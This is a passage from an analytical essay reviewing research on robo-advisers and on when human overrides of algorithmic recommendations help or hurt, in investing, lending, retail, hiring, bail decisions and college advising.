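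The estimate of 30 basis points also depends on η. In the same approximation, the extra benefit needed to explain a given difference in quit rates is proportional to η, so halving η would lower the estimate to about 15 basis points. Greig and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold under reasonable changes in η, so the finding that the benefit is positive is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

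The 9.6% also includes the value of staying longer. At the estimated quit rates, the average client stays for about 101 months with a low-retention adviser and 110 with a high-retention one. In the model, each month is worth about 0.6% of the client's wealth, so the additional ten months or so are worth around 6%. About two-thirds of the value of a better adviser therefore comes from assuming a high value for staying. If the only gain from staying were the assumed investment return, those extra months would be worth about 2%.

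The figures for confidence are imprecise as well. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 10 to 51 years for the 20-year estimate and about 8.5 to 17 years for the 12-year estimate. If the errors in the two estimated monthly benefits were independent, the interval for the 30-basis-point estimate would run from −17 to +77 basis points. The errors are probably positively correlated, because both estimates depend on the same η, so the true interval is likely to be narrower.

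The researchers also assumed that all clients begin with the same, correct estimate of the extra return. But low-retention advisers may leave their clients more pessimistic as well as less sure. In the model, such pessimism can only show up as lower confidence or a smaller monthly benefit.

The data give little sign that newer clients react more strongly to a losing month than longer-standing ones, as they should if clients learn in the way the model describes. Among clients of low-retention advisers, a losing month led to about 16 extra departures per 10,000 newer clients and 14 per 10,000 longer-standing ones. Having a high-retention adviser prevented 12 departures per 10,000 among newer clients and 19 among longer-standing ones, though that difference could easily be chance. These last estimates lean in the opposite direction from the claim in the paper's introduction that advisers matter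 more for newer clients.

The 2023 version described the study as one of algorithm aversion, in which advisers ease clients' discomfort with software. In the 2025 estimates, the monthly benefit is positive for both types of adviser, so the average client seems to gain something from the service besides returns. People who strongly dislike algorithms may never have joined.

### Is it good for clients to stay?

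The answer depends partly on how much the service improves clients' portfolios. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) examines changes in the portfolios of 55,000 people who had managed their own money before joining the Vanguard service between 2015 and 2017.

| Average client | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 56% | 59% |
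| Share in bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Share in cash | 19% | 2% |
| Share of fund holdings in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Yearly running costs of funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| Expected yearly return above the risk-free rate | 3.22% | 3.03% |
| Volatility | 9.29% | 7.82% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.329 | 0.382 |

Joining the service made portfolios safer without raising their expected return. At the volatility portfolios had before joining, the rise in the Sharpe ratio would be worth about 0.49 percentage points of return a year (0.053 × 9.29%). This figure excludes fees, because the expected returns are based on each portfolio's exposure to the world stock market. The service charged up to 0.30% a year, but clients saved 0.13 points on fund costs, which leaves a gain of about 0.32 points, or $1,300 a year on the median balance of $408,000 before joining. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather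 than causal because clients chose when to join, although the algorithm made the changes to their portfolios.

The extra return of 2.5% a year that Greig and colleagues assumed looks much too high as a measure of what the service adds. They compared the actual returns of advised clients with those of people who managed their own money, some of whom held only cash in certain months and missed gains while markets were rising. Expected returns, estimated from the risks in each client's portfolio, were slightly lower after clients joined.

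The gains were also very uneven. Sharpe ratios rose by almost 0.3 for people who had held no stocks, but by much less for those who already had at least 40% in stocks. Clients saved about six hours a year on the firm's website, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450. But the six hours don't account for the roughly two hours that clients with their own adviser spent in meetings, so those clients probably saved closer to four hours.

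Most of these gains come from joining, and a client may keep them after she leaves. If she holds the same index funds and rebalances them herself, she stays diversified and saves the 0.30% fee. But leaving could cost her far more than the fee if she goes back to keeping a fifth of her money in cash, or panics and sells everything. Neither paper's main results include what clients held after leaving.

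One can still put rough limits on the financial value of better retention. After three years, high-retention advisers had kept an additional 3.8% of their clients. If all of those clients would otherwise have moved to cash, keeping them raised the average expected return across all clients by about 0.12 points a year (3.8% × 3.03%). After one year, the same calculation gives only 0.02 points. If all of those clients would instead have kept the same funds on their own, staying cost an average of 0.01 points in unnecessary fees. The true value is probably between these limits, before counting any benefit from planning or peace of mind.

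Some evidence suggests that many clients kept investing after they left. Those who left low-retention advisers were 50% more likely than other leavers to keep investing with the same firm on their own. Utkus described one group of well-organised investors who joined, had their portfolios checked and then left. An adviser who persuaded them to stay would help the firm more than the clients.

Rossi and Utkus conclude that the clients who benefit most from the service are less likely to leave. This would make high retention more reassuring, but their evidence is limited. Clients who had paid high fund fees before joining were less likely to quit, while those who had held more in stocks were more likely to quit. The share clients had previously held in cash or in international funds did not clearly predict quitting, even though both were linked to how much they gained by joining.

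The firm's gain is easier to establish because the firm earns fees for as long as the client stays. Greig and colleagues estimate in one part of their paper that a high-retention adviser raises the lifetime fees from a client by 0.16% of her assets, and in another part by 0.26%. This amounts to $1.6 million to $2.6 million for every $1 billion under management. Vanguard later rewarded advisers for keeping clients enrolled, which led to the SEC's order. Given these fees, the practice made commercial sense whether or not each client was better off staying.

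### Clients without an adviser of their own

Greig and colleagues had no comparison group without advisers. If even the low-retention advisers kept many clients enrolled, the total effect of having an adviser would be much larger than the difference between high- and low-retention advisers. It could also be smaller, if some advisers made clients more likely to leave.

Rossi and Utkus provide a rough comparison between levels of service. Clients with up to $500,000 had no dedicated adviser, and most spoke to an adviser only in the month they joined. Clients with between $500,000 and $1 million had a dedicated adviser, and clients with over $1 million had a more experienced one who served fewer clients. After four years, 76% of the lowest group were still enrolled, compared with 83% of the middle group and almost 90% of the highest.

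Rossi and Utkus see this as a sign that the human side of the service matters. But the groups also differed in wealth, which determined the level of service, so statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the effect of wealth from the effect of service. Comparing clients just below $500,000 with clients just above it would be more convincing, because they would be nearly alike except for the adviser. That comparison still would not show what happens without human contact, because every client talked to an adviser before joining.

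These data also cannot show whether overrides helped clients. Clients could ask an adviser to change their holdings, but Rossi and Utkus could not observe these requests and had heard only that they were rare. A few changes could have greatly helped or harmed individual clients without affecting the averages. Some high-retention advisers may even have kept clients by agreeing to such requests, and if only one client in a hundred made one, the effect would probably not have shown up in the comparison of returns.

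## What happens when the client has the final say?

In a French workplace savings plan, people who were free to ignore a robo-adviser earned almost as much as they would have if the software had acted without asking. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, estimate the difference at about 0.05 percentage points a year or less. But at an American firm, clients who picked their own stocks from a list generated by a formula earned 25 percentage points less over two years than clients who let the firm pick for them.

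Neither study involved a human adviser, so both cover only the client's part of the portfolio review. In a hybrid service, that part comes last, after any adviser's.

### A robo-adviser that has to ask

The asset manager Amundi launched the French service in August 2017 for employees who receive part of their pay as money to invest. They choose from a menu of funds and normally cannot withdraw the money for five years or until retirement. Employees answer questions about their age, investment horizon, financial knowledge and attitude to risk, and the software proposes a mix of funds from the menu. If the employee accepts, it makes the trades. If her account later drifts too far from the target, she gets an email, and the software rebalances the account only if she logs in and approves.

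By November 2018, about 190,000 employees had begun signing up for the service, and about 175,000 of them (92%) had declined it. Bianchi and Brière followed the 14,635 employees who subscribed (with 18,164 accounts) and a random sample of 20,000 who declined. Their data run from January 2016 to June 2021.

| Outcome | Average | Change after subscribing, relative to people who declined |
|---|---|---|
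| Logins per month | 1.0 | +0.28 |
| Changes of allocation per month | 0.05 | +0.09 |
| Changes on the investor's own initiative | 0.02 | +0.003 (could be chance) |
| Share in stocks | 22% | +3 points |
| Yearly return after fund fees | 3% | +2.6 points |

Subscribers logged in more often after joining, although the increase was only half as large when the researchers left out the month of joining. Almost all the extra trading came from the software's proposals. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), an interview about the study, argues for keeping people involved partly because alerts may teach them to manage money. That may be true, but the study did not measure learning, and subscribers made hardly any more changes of their own than before.

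After an alert, subscribers rebalanced 44% of the time. When they rebalanced, with or without an alert, they followed the software's proposal about 85% of the time. If that rate also holds after alerts, they carried out roughly 37% of the proposals as written. When subscribers did not follow a proposal, they therefore usually did nothing and only occasionally rebalanced in a different way.

Subscribers were least likely to act when markets fell. In the last three months of 2018 and in February and March 2020, they rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Rebalancing after a fall usually means buying more of what has just lost money, so one would expect people to hesitate.

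### Did subscribers really gain 2.6 points a year?

Employees chose whether to subscribe, so the subscribers may have been about to change their habits anyway. To address this, Bianchi and Brière compared each account with itself before and after subscription, which removes any lasting difference between people. Their main comparison group was people interested enough to start the process, and the two groups had followed similar paths in the six months before subscription.

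They also worked out when the people who declined would have received alerts. In a month with an alert, subscribers were 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance than people whose accounts had drifted just as far but who got no alert. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the timing of an alert depends largely on the market and not on the decision to subscribe. The comparison slightly favors the software, because the researchers assumed that what the people who declined held when they answered the questionnaire was their target, and those people may never have meant to stick to it.

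The evidence on returns is much weaker. The estimated gain is 2.6 points against people who began the process and declined, 2.9 against people who ignored the offer, and 4.2 against employees whose firms never offered it. A fourth estimate, 6.2 points, comes from predicting whether a person subscribed from the share of her colleagues who did, but Bianchi and Brière warn that colleagues can also influence each other's portfolios directly. All four estimates are positive, but they differ widely for accounts that earned an average of 3% a year.

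The change in portfolios is also too small to explain the gain. Subscribers put an extra 3% of their money in stocks. Even if stocks had beaten everything else in the account by 10 points a year, that would have added only 0.3 points. Subscribers also earned 1.2 points a year more than 1,295 people who had declined the service and already held about the recommended share in stocks, so Bianchi and Brière attribute nearly half of the gain to better rebalancing. But subscribers had only about one percentage point more of their money in stocks than this group, so most of the 1.2 points must come from timing, the choice of funds, or differences between the people.

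The researchers argue that luck cannot explain the higher returns, because a standard model of investment risks produces almost the same figure. But that calculation uses the returns each type of risk happened to earn in those years, so it cannot rule out a lucky period. When they assumed constant expected returns instead, the gain fell to between 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year. That is still well worth having, since half a point on the average balance of €34,811 is about €174 a year, while the service costs an investor with that balance around €257 over 17 years.

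### What full automation would have added

To measure how the client's final say affected returns, Bianchi and Brière calculated what subscribers, who had already accepted a target, would have earned if the software had rebalanced their accounts at every alert. From September 2017 to June 2021, they would have gained 12.85%. They actually gained 12.61%, while people who had declined to subscribe and held a similar share in stocks gained 7.03%.

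The paper gives the yearly cost of keeping control as 0.025 percentage points in one place and 0.054 in another. The second figure fits the cumulative returns better and comes to about €19 a year on the average balance.

That is reassuring, but it does not mean that subscribers judged the alerts well, because ignoring them could hardly have cost much on average. Accounts were far enough from their targets to trigger an alert in only 8.6% of months, and in those months their share in stocks was about 6 percentage points off. If stocks earn 5 percentage points a year more than the rest of the account, that gap changes the return by about 0.3 points a year while it lasts. Averaged over all months, the change is less than 0.03 points a year, and it can be a gain or a loss depending on whether the account holds too much or too little in stocks.

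Individual results varied far more. Full automation would have added at least 0.4 points a year for a quarter of subscribers and subtracted at least 0.3 for another quarter. One subscriber in a hundred would have earned at least 4.1 points more, and one in a hundred at least 8.7 points less. The gains and losses nearly cancel, much as they did when the German bankers departed from the AI's advice.

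The 0.054-point figure also covers only people who accepted the service. The client's most drastic veto is to refuse it altogether, as 92% of those who considered it did. Some of them probably had good portfolios already or did not want to pay. But *Human–Robot Interaction*, a 2021 study of a Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform by Ge, Zheng, Tian and Liao, found that investors who had suffered more defaults when choosing loans themselves were less likely to use the robo-adviser. If savers behave in the same way, refusals will be most common among the people with the most to gain.

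### Clients who picked from the formula's list

Joel Greenblatt, an American fund manager, ran a service called Formula Investing that used a simple formula to rank companies by return on capital (profit relative to the money invested in the business) and earnings yield (profit relative to the price of the company). Clients could have the firm buy top-ranked stocks on a fixed schedule, or choose stocks from the same list and trade them when they liked.

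Greenblatt (2012), in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market*, reports that over the first two years, automatic accounts gained 84.1% after expenses and self-managed accounts gained 59.4%, while the S&P 500 gained 62.7%. On $10,000, the automatic accounts gained $2,470 more than the self-managed ones.

Greenblatt describes four mistakes in the self-managed accounts. Clients avoided companies with bad news, which were often cheap for that reason and included many of the biggest winners. They gave up on the formula after it had lagged the market for a while. They sold after prices fell, even if their own stocks had fallen less than the market. They also bought more after a good run. The best self-managed account belonged to a client who bought stocks from the list at the start and never traded again.

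These are plausible mistakes, and three of the four are about market timing. An investor with 71% of her money in the automatic portfolio and 29% in cash earning nothing would also have gained 59.4%. Greenblatt says that many self-managed clients sold stocks without replacing them, so idle cash in a rising market could account for much of the gap. The same habit would have helped them in a falling market. He does not give the risk of either kind of account, so readers cannot compare their Sharpe ratios.

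The comparison has other weaknesses. Clients chose their own type of account, and more than 90% chose the automatic one, so the self-managed clients were an unusual minority who wanted to pick stocks. The results cover only two years. Greenblatt was reporting on his own firm's product, and he didn't say how many accounts there were or how much their results varied. The account that never traded is a single case, chosen because it performed best.

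The formula may not have been as good as the 84.1% suggests. LeCompte's *Does the Magic Formula Produce Enchanting Returns?* compares the automatic accounts from May 2009 to June 2011 with two exchange-traded funds, one holding the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts and the other holding smaller companies. All three did about equally well, and the automatic accounts' small lead came entirely from the first month. Some of those accounts had paid no advisory fee until the end of 2010. The comparison undermines Greenblatt's claim that clients spoiled a winning system, but not the narrower finding that they did worse than the accounts that followed the list mechanically.

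### Advice that takes effect unless the client objects

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning people to different services. They recruited 1,000 people in Britain, of whom 742 invested £50 of experimental money over ten weeks in 2022. The researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios.

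Participants first chose one of five lotteries, which the researchers used to estimate how much risk each person would accept. One group of 256 then invested without help. A second group of 242 saw a recommended portfolio every week but had to enter it themselves. For the remaining 244, the software put the recommended portfolio in place each week unless they overrode it.

The market's cash-like asset lost 10% every week. Each of its two risky assets rose by 180% in one of three equally likely outcomes and lost 90% in the other two. They rose in different outcomes, so an equal split between them gained 45% in two of the three outcomes and lost 90% in the third. The last asset, which arrived in week seven, looked attractive beside the others but was worse in every outcome than a mix of them. It rose 20% in two outcomes and fell 64% in the third, while a mix of 40% cash and 30% in each risky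 asset rose 23% or fell 58%.

Lambrecht and colleagues measured mistakes with certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person would value just as much. If someone would swap an even chance of £30 or £70 for a guaranteed £45, then £45 is the certainty equivalent for her, although the average payout is £50. For each week, the researchers calculated this value per pound invested and multiplied the ten weekly values together:

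**loss = £50 × (product of the best weekly values − product of the actual weekly values)**

Small weekly mistakes compound. If the best portfolio is worth £0.92 per pound each week and the chosen one £0.90, the loss on £50 over ten weeks is 50 × (0.92¹⁰ − 0.90¹⁰), or about £4.30.

| Result | No advice | Advice only | Advice by default, with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss compared with the best strategy | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
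| Weeks in which the portfolio moved closer to the client's interest | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Cases with a correct balance between the two risky assets | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in the trap asset, weeks 7 to 10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Investors entirely in cash in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

Advice alone saved participants £4.63, and putting it into effect by default saved another £2.82. The default made a large difference to tasks that required action every week, such as rebalancing, but little difference to the trap asset, probably because avoiding that asset required no action.

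People in the default group still checked their portfolios. In the last week, 56% of them visited the platform, compared with 42% of those who only received advice. About two-thirds of the default group's visits were to look at the portfolio or confirm it, and the rest were to change it. People strayed further from the recommendation after a week in which every risky asset had fallen, and once the trap asset was available. One participant wrote to the researchers that the trap asset was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that the bot would have to be overruled.

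Overrides could only do harm in this experiment. The researchers designed the software to give the best possible answer, so full automation would have had a loss of zero by definition, and participants had no private information about the assets. They might have known their own taste for risk better than the software did, since it inferred this from a single choice of lottery. But if a participant corrected a wrong inference, the results would have counted the correction as a mistake. Lambrecht and colleagues also caution that the size of the gains would not carry over to real markets, where cash does not lose 10% a week.

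### Meeting the advice halfway

An algorithm's advice can be unreliable. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, Korean employees divided an imaginary balance among eleven products, saw one of two AI portfolios, and could then revise their choice. Their bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation. The AI portfolios came from two OpenAI models that received identical information about the products in spring 2024, but GPT-4 Turbo put 60% in high-risk products and GPT-4o put 20%. Each model was also inconsistent. The portfolio shown to employees was the model's most common answer to 100 identical requests, but GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer only 32 times and GPT-4o only 16.

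Participants partly followed the recommendations they saw. The two groups' final portfolios differed by 14 points in high-risk products, about a third of the 40-point difference between the recommendations. For the other features that the advice clearly affected, such as expected return, volatility and the number of products, 28% to 40% of the difference carried over to the final portfolios.

Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios. Nearly all of these moved towards the advice, and on average they went about half of the way. This captures more of the benefit of good advice than it may seem, because the cost of holding the wrong amount of risk grows with the square of the error. In a standard model of an investor who likes return and dislikes variance,

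**yearly cost = ½ × *A* × σ² × (actual share in stocks − best share)²,**

where σ is the volatility of stocks and *A* measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Take the earlier assumptions that stocks earn 5 points a year over cash with a volatility of 20%, and suppose that 60% in stocks is best for the 45-year-old with $200,000. Then *A* is about 2.1, and holding 80% instead costs her the equivalent of $333 a year. If she moves halfway, to 70%, the cost falls to $83. If 19% of such clients did not move at all and the rest went halfway, they would avoid about 61% of the total cost.

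Real participants would have captured less, because they also made changes unrelated to the advice. People whose first portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than the AI's made revisions about 16% larger than others did, but did not end up significantly closer to the recommendation. They seem to have sensed a problem without being sure what it was. The Sharpe ratios are uncertain because the product information did not include correlations and the researchers assumed that returns were uncorrelated. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the two AI portfolios would swap places in the ranking.

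Confidence better predicted who resisted the advice. Afterwards, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were wrong about this had moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have formed this opinion only after rejecting the advice, since the question came at the end.

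A short explanation of the recommendation made no clear difference to how closely participants followed it. Those who read one closed 41% of the difference between the two portfolios and those who didn't closed 32%, a gap that could be due to chance. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real clients of a French robo-adviser, in which explaining the recommended risk score did not bring the improvement in acceptance expected from earlier research.

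### When the client's final say is expensive

The results look contradictory largely because the studies compare the client with different alternatives. A client who follows some of the advice usually does better than one who gets none, but worse than software that carries out good advice every time.

| Setting | If the client does nothing | Compared with no advice | Compared with full automation |
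|---|---|---|---|
| French savings plan | Account drifts | Gain of 0.5 to 2.6 points a year | Loss of 0.025 to 0.054 points a year |
| Formula Investing, self-managed | Keeps the same stocks | Not measured | Loss of 25 points over two years |
| British experiment, advice only | Portfolio drifts | Gain of £4.63 on £50 | Loss of £5.37 |
| British experiment, default | Software carries out the advice | Gain of £7.45 on £50 | Loss of £2.55 |

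The French and British results for advice alone still differ widely in the last column. In both, the default was that nothing happened unless the client acted. But a French account was rarely more than a few points from its target, while a British participant's portfolio could change drastically in a single week. Formula Investing gave its clients even more discretion, because they could choose which stocks to buy and whether to be in the market at all, which are much bigger decisions than occasionally refusing to rebalance.

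Clients who follow only part of an algorithm's advice lose some of the benefit when the advice is good, but limit the damage when it is bad. In the British experiment, every departure from the software's portfolio moved the client away from the right answer. In the Korean one, clients who received the riskier portfolio were assigned it at random, and they avoided most of its effect by sticking partly to their own plans. Clients cannot easily tell good advice from bad, and the Korean participants' confidence in their own portfolios suggests that they are poor judges of the difference.

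Firms might accept some drawbacks of client control if it persuaded more people to use the service. Bianchi and Brière cite laboratory experiments in which people relied on an algorithm more readily when they could adjust it. But more than 90% of Formula Investing's clients gave up control when the firm offered to take over, and 92% of the French employees who considered a robo-adviser that left them in charge declined it. The two groups came to these services for very different reasons, and neither study offered the same people a service both with and without the final say. In the British experiment, about 80% of people signed up whether or not they expected help from software.

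A Betterment or Vanguard client who has accepted a portfolio is in much the same position as the British participants with the default, because she stays on target even if she ignores the service. The decisions likely to cost her the most are her first, when she accepts or edits the portfolio, and any decision to sell everything in a crash. The French data provide little evidence about selling in a crash, because the market falls of 2018 and 2020 were short and most of the savers could not withdraw their money.

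## Do overrides help in other fields where they are recorded?

In studies of hiring, bail and retail, people who overrode an algorithm's recommendations made results worse on average, but in a lending experiment, extra discretion improved them. Overrides by some reviewers and in some kinds of cases did much better than average, apparently because the reviewer had relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

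### Lending and retail

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 companies that lend to their customers by selling goods on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a business will pay on time. Credit2B turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line for each customer.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that could raise or lower the recommended credit line, with instructions to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw no change. Many of them could already depart from the recommendation, sometimes with a manager's approval, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

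Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the true override rate is unknown. Costello and colleagues instead compared what each customer owed with the recommended credit line. The two differed by 62% on average, and the gap grew by 18% more among lenders who had the slider. These lenders made many small cuts and a few large increases. They moved credit towards customers with lower scores but did not lend more in total.

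That sounds risky, but over the next two months late payments fell by 13% more among the lenders with the slider. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by 2 to 3 points more. The benefit depended heavily on the type of customer:

| Customers | Payment and credit quality with the slider |
|---|---|
| All | Better |
| Private companies without social media accounts | Better |
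| Private companies with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Companies listed on the stock market | No clear difference |
| Companies with many competing lenders | Worse |

The lenders did best with companies that have little public information available about them. Their files contain details that a neural network would not have, such as a customer's assurance that "we will eventually pay you guys" because the lender had offered generous terms. The further lenders departed from the recommended line, the more likely they were to have recorded a comment about the customer.

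The slider made results worse where several lenders competed for the same customer. Costello and colleagues think the lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, and report that orders grew by 68% more for lenders with the slider. The motive is plausible, but the 68% figure is hard to believe because total lending barely changed and the order data rely partly on customers' own projections.

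Random assignment makes the overall improvement fairly convincing, though two months is a short time to judge credit. The differences between types of customer are less certain, because the researchers did not register these comparisons in advance. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

In a retail experiment, the effect of overrides also varied between cases, but on average they reduced profitability by 5.77%. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has less sales history to learn from for newer products, while a merchant may know why demand is rising.

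*Rise of the Machines: The Impact of Automated Underwriting* reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Software that approved loans by itself earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complex ones. These underwriters were working in place of the software, not reviewing it, but the result still shows that people are not automatically better at hard cases. They probably do better only when they have information the software lacks.

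More recent evidence from China supports this. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, describe an earlier AI-only period from 2021 to mid-2023, after which the loan officers returned.

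### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could follow the rating or overrule it. The firms mostly wanted people who would stay. Half of those who left did so within about 99 days, after the firm had paid for weeks of training.

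Introducing the test increased the time that new hires stayed by about 25%. Managers used it very differently, though, which let the researchers ask whether those who departed from it more often made better hires. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool went without a job:

**exception rate = exceptions made / largest number of exceptions possible**

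Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow hire produces two exceptions, because two green applicants were not hired. Hiring both yellow applicants would have produced six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate across nearly 3,700 applicant pools was 22%. This is not the share of hires in which managers overrode the test, since one hire can count as many exceptions.

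A manager might hire a yellow applicant because the interview revealed a real strength, because the applicant shares her hobbies, or because she overrates her ability to read people. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate about 10 percentage points higher made hires who stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had found a real strength, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better hires. So bias or error must explain some of the exceptions, although individual managers may still have made good ones.

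Managers who made many exceptions may have faced unusually weak green applicants. To check, Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later with those hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red one, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, which could be chance.

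The check may exaggerate a manager's original mistake, because if she eventually hires some of the applicants she passed over, she probably picks the better ones. The data also omit job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception even though the manager had no choice. The main result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often.

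Managers could also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work harder. The researchers found no sign of this in output per hour, which they could observe for about a quarter of hires.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

The most detailed record of overrides comes from a large city in the eastern United States, where an algorithm advises judges on whom to release before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyses 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

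A judge may override because she is more lenient than the algorithm's designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement tests her skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

**effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm at the judge's release rate**

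Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again. If a judge releases 83 defendants out of 100, those 83 are compared with the 83 the algorithm ranks as safest. A judge who wants to release more people but ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does scores zero.

Some of the 83 the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody saw how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges faced similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if a judge had released everyone below that score.

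Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The latest version of the paper, by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same split.

The 2023 version also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random. This is a more fragile claim. About 15.9% of the released defendants committed misconduct, while the estimate for releasing everyone is 14.7%. With 83% released, those two figures imply that the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of

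(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%.

On that estimate, judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and dividing by 0.17 makes the uncertainty about six times larger. The detained group's true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, so the judges may have detained the riskier people. The evidence that they did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that they did worse than chance.

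Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise, so the gap between good and bad judges was not just luck. Experience, political affiliation and a background as a prosecutor did not clearly predict performance, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. How often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict performance either, so a firm that ranked its advisers by override rate could miss its best and worst reviewers.

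### Telling private information from noise

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have, and Angelova and colleagues devised a test of this.

They trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the information the original algorithm used. This imitation reproduces a judge's consistent habits, such as being strict with people on probation. It leaves out everything else that influences her, including useful private information, moods and irrelevant impressions. Comparing the judge's decisions with the imitation's shows whether those other influences improved her decisions overall.

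If a judge's imitation produces a misconduct rate of 15% and the judge herself achieves 13%, whatever she adds to her usual rules is valuable. A judge whose imitation also produces 15% but who has a rate of 17% herself would do better by following her own rules mechanically. In the real data, the better judges outperformed their imitations, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

The judges' answers to a survey fit this pattern. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Irrelevant events also swayed the weaker judges. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer unrelated defendants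 in the following work periods. The better judges did not react this way. An adviser might make the same mistake after one client's portfolio collapses.

College advising offers a different test because the human chooses an action instead of predicting an outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a trial at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. The data cover 5,269 meetings between five advisers and their students. The study has no override rate because the historical risk scores had not survived in usable form.

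Consider two students who look identical in the university's records. An adviser suggests career counselling to only one of them. If knowing which one helps to predict their later grades, then the records are missing something:

**P(outcome | action, records) ≠ P(outcome | records)**

The counselling may have changed the grades, or the adviser may have chosen that student because of something she learned in conversation. Schechtman and colleagues prove that this kind of data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Five of the 20 kinds of intervention passed the test, and the researchers estimate that advisers were plausibly using information the algorithm lacked in about two in three of their interventions. This estimate is generous because passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not establish it. Testing 20 kinds of intervention at the usual 5% level would also produce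 about one pass by chance for each outcome tested.

The advisers' notes make the explanation more believable. One student had a medical condition that prevented long walks, so the adviser built a timetable around nearby classrooms. The software could not have identified this need. However, Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions where the programme had significant benefits. Those benefits came from the programme as a whole, so they cannot show how much the advisers' judgement contributed.

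Schechtman and colleagues' strict, three-part definition of expertise works well for portfolios. Suppose an adviser learns that the 45-year-old with $200,000 is about to lose her job, and cuts her share in stocks from 80% to 60%. The change is expert only if it leaves her better off, if the adviser made it because of the job, and if it helps her more than it would help a similar client with a secure job. An adviser who moves every client to 60% fails the second condition, even if stocks crash that year and all the clients lose less as a result.

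A wealth manager could check an override's effect on returns by pricing the portfolio the adviser rejected, but it would still need to find out what the adviser knew.

### Are people and AI better together?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of many experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but it did better than either where people alone had outperformed the AI. The AI systems in those experiments are weaker than today's, so the average is now mostly of historical interest. The link between how well the combination does and whether people or the AI are stronger is more likely to last.

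A combination can be useful without beating the better of the two. For example, when hiring managers used the test, the people they chose stayed about 25% longer than those hired before it, so the combination beat the managers alone. But the managers who departed from the test most had the worst results, which suggests that following it more closely would have worked even better.

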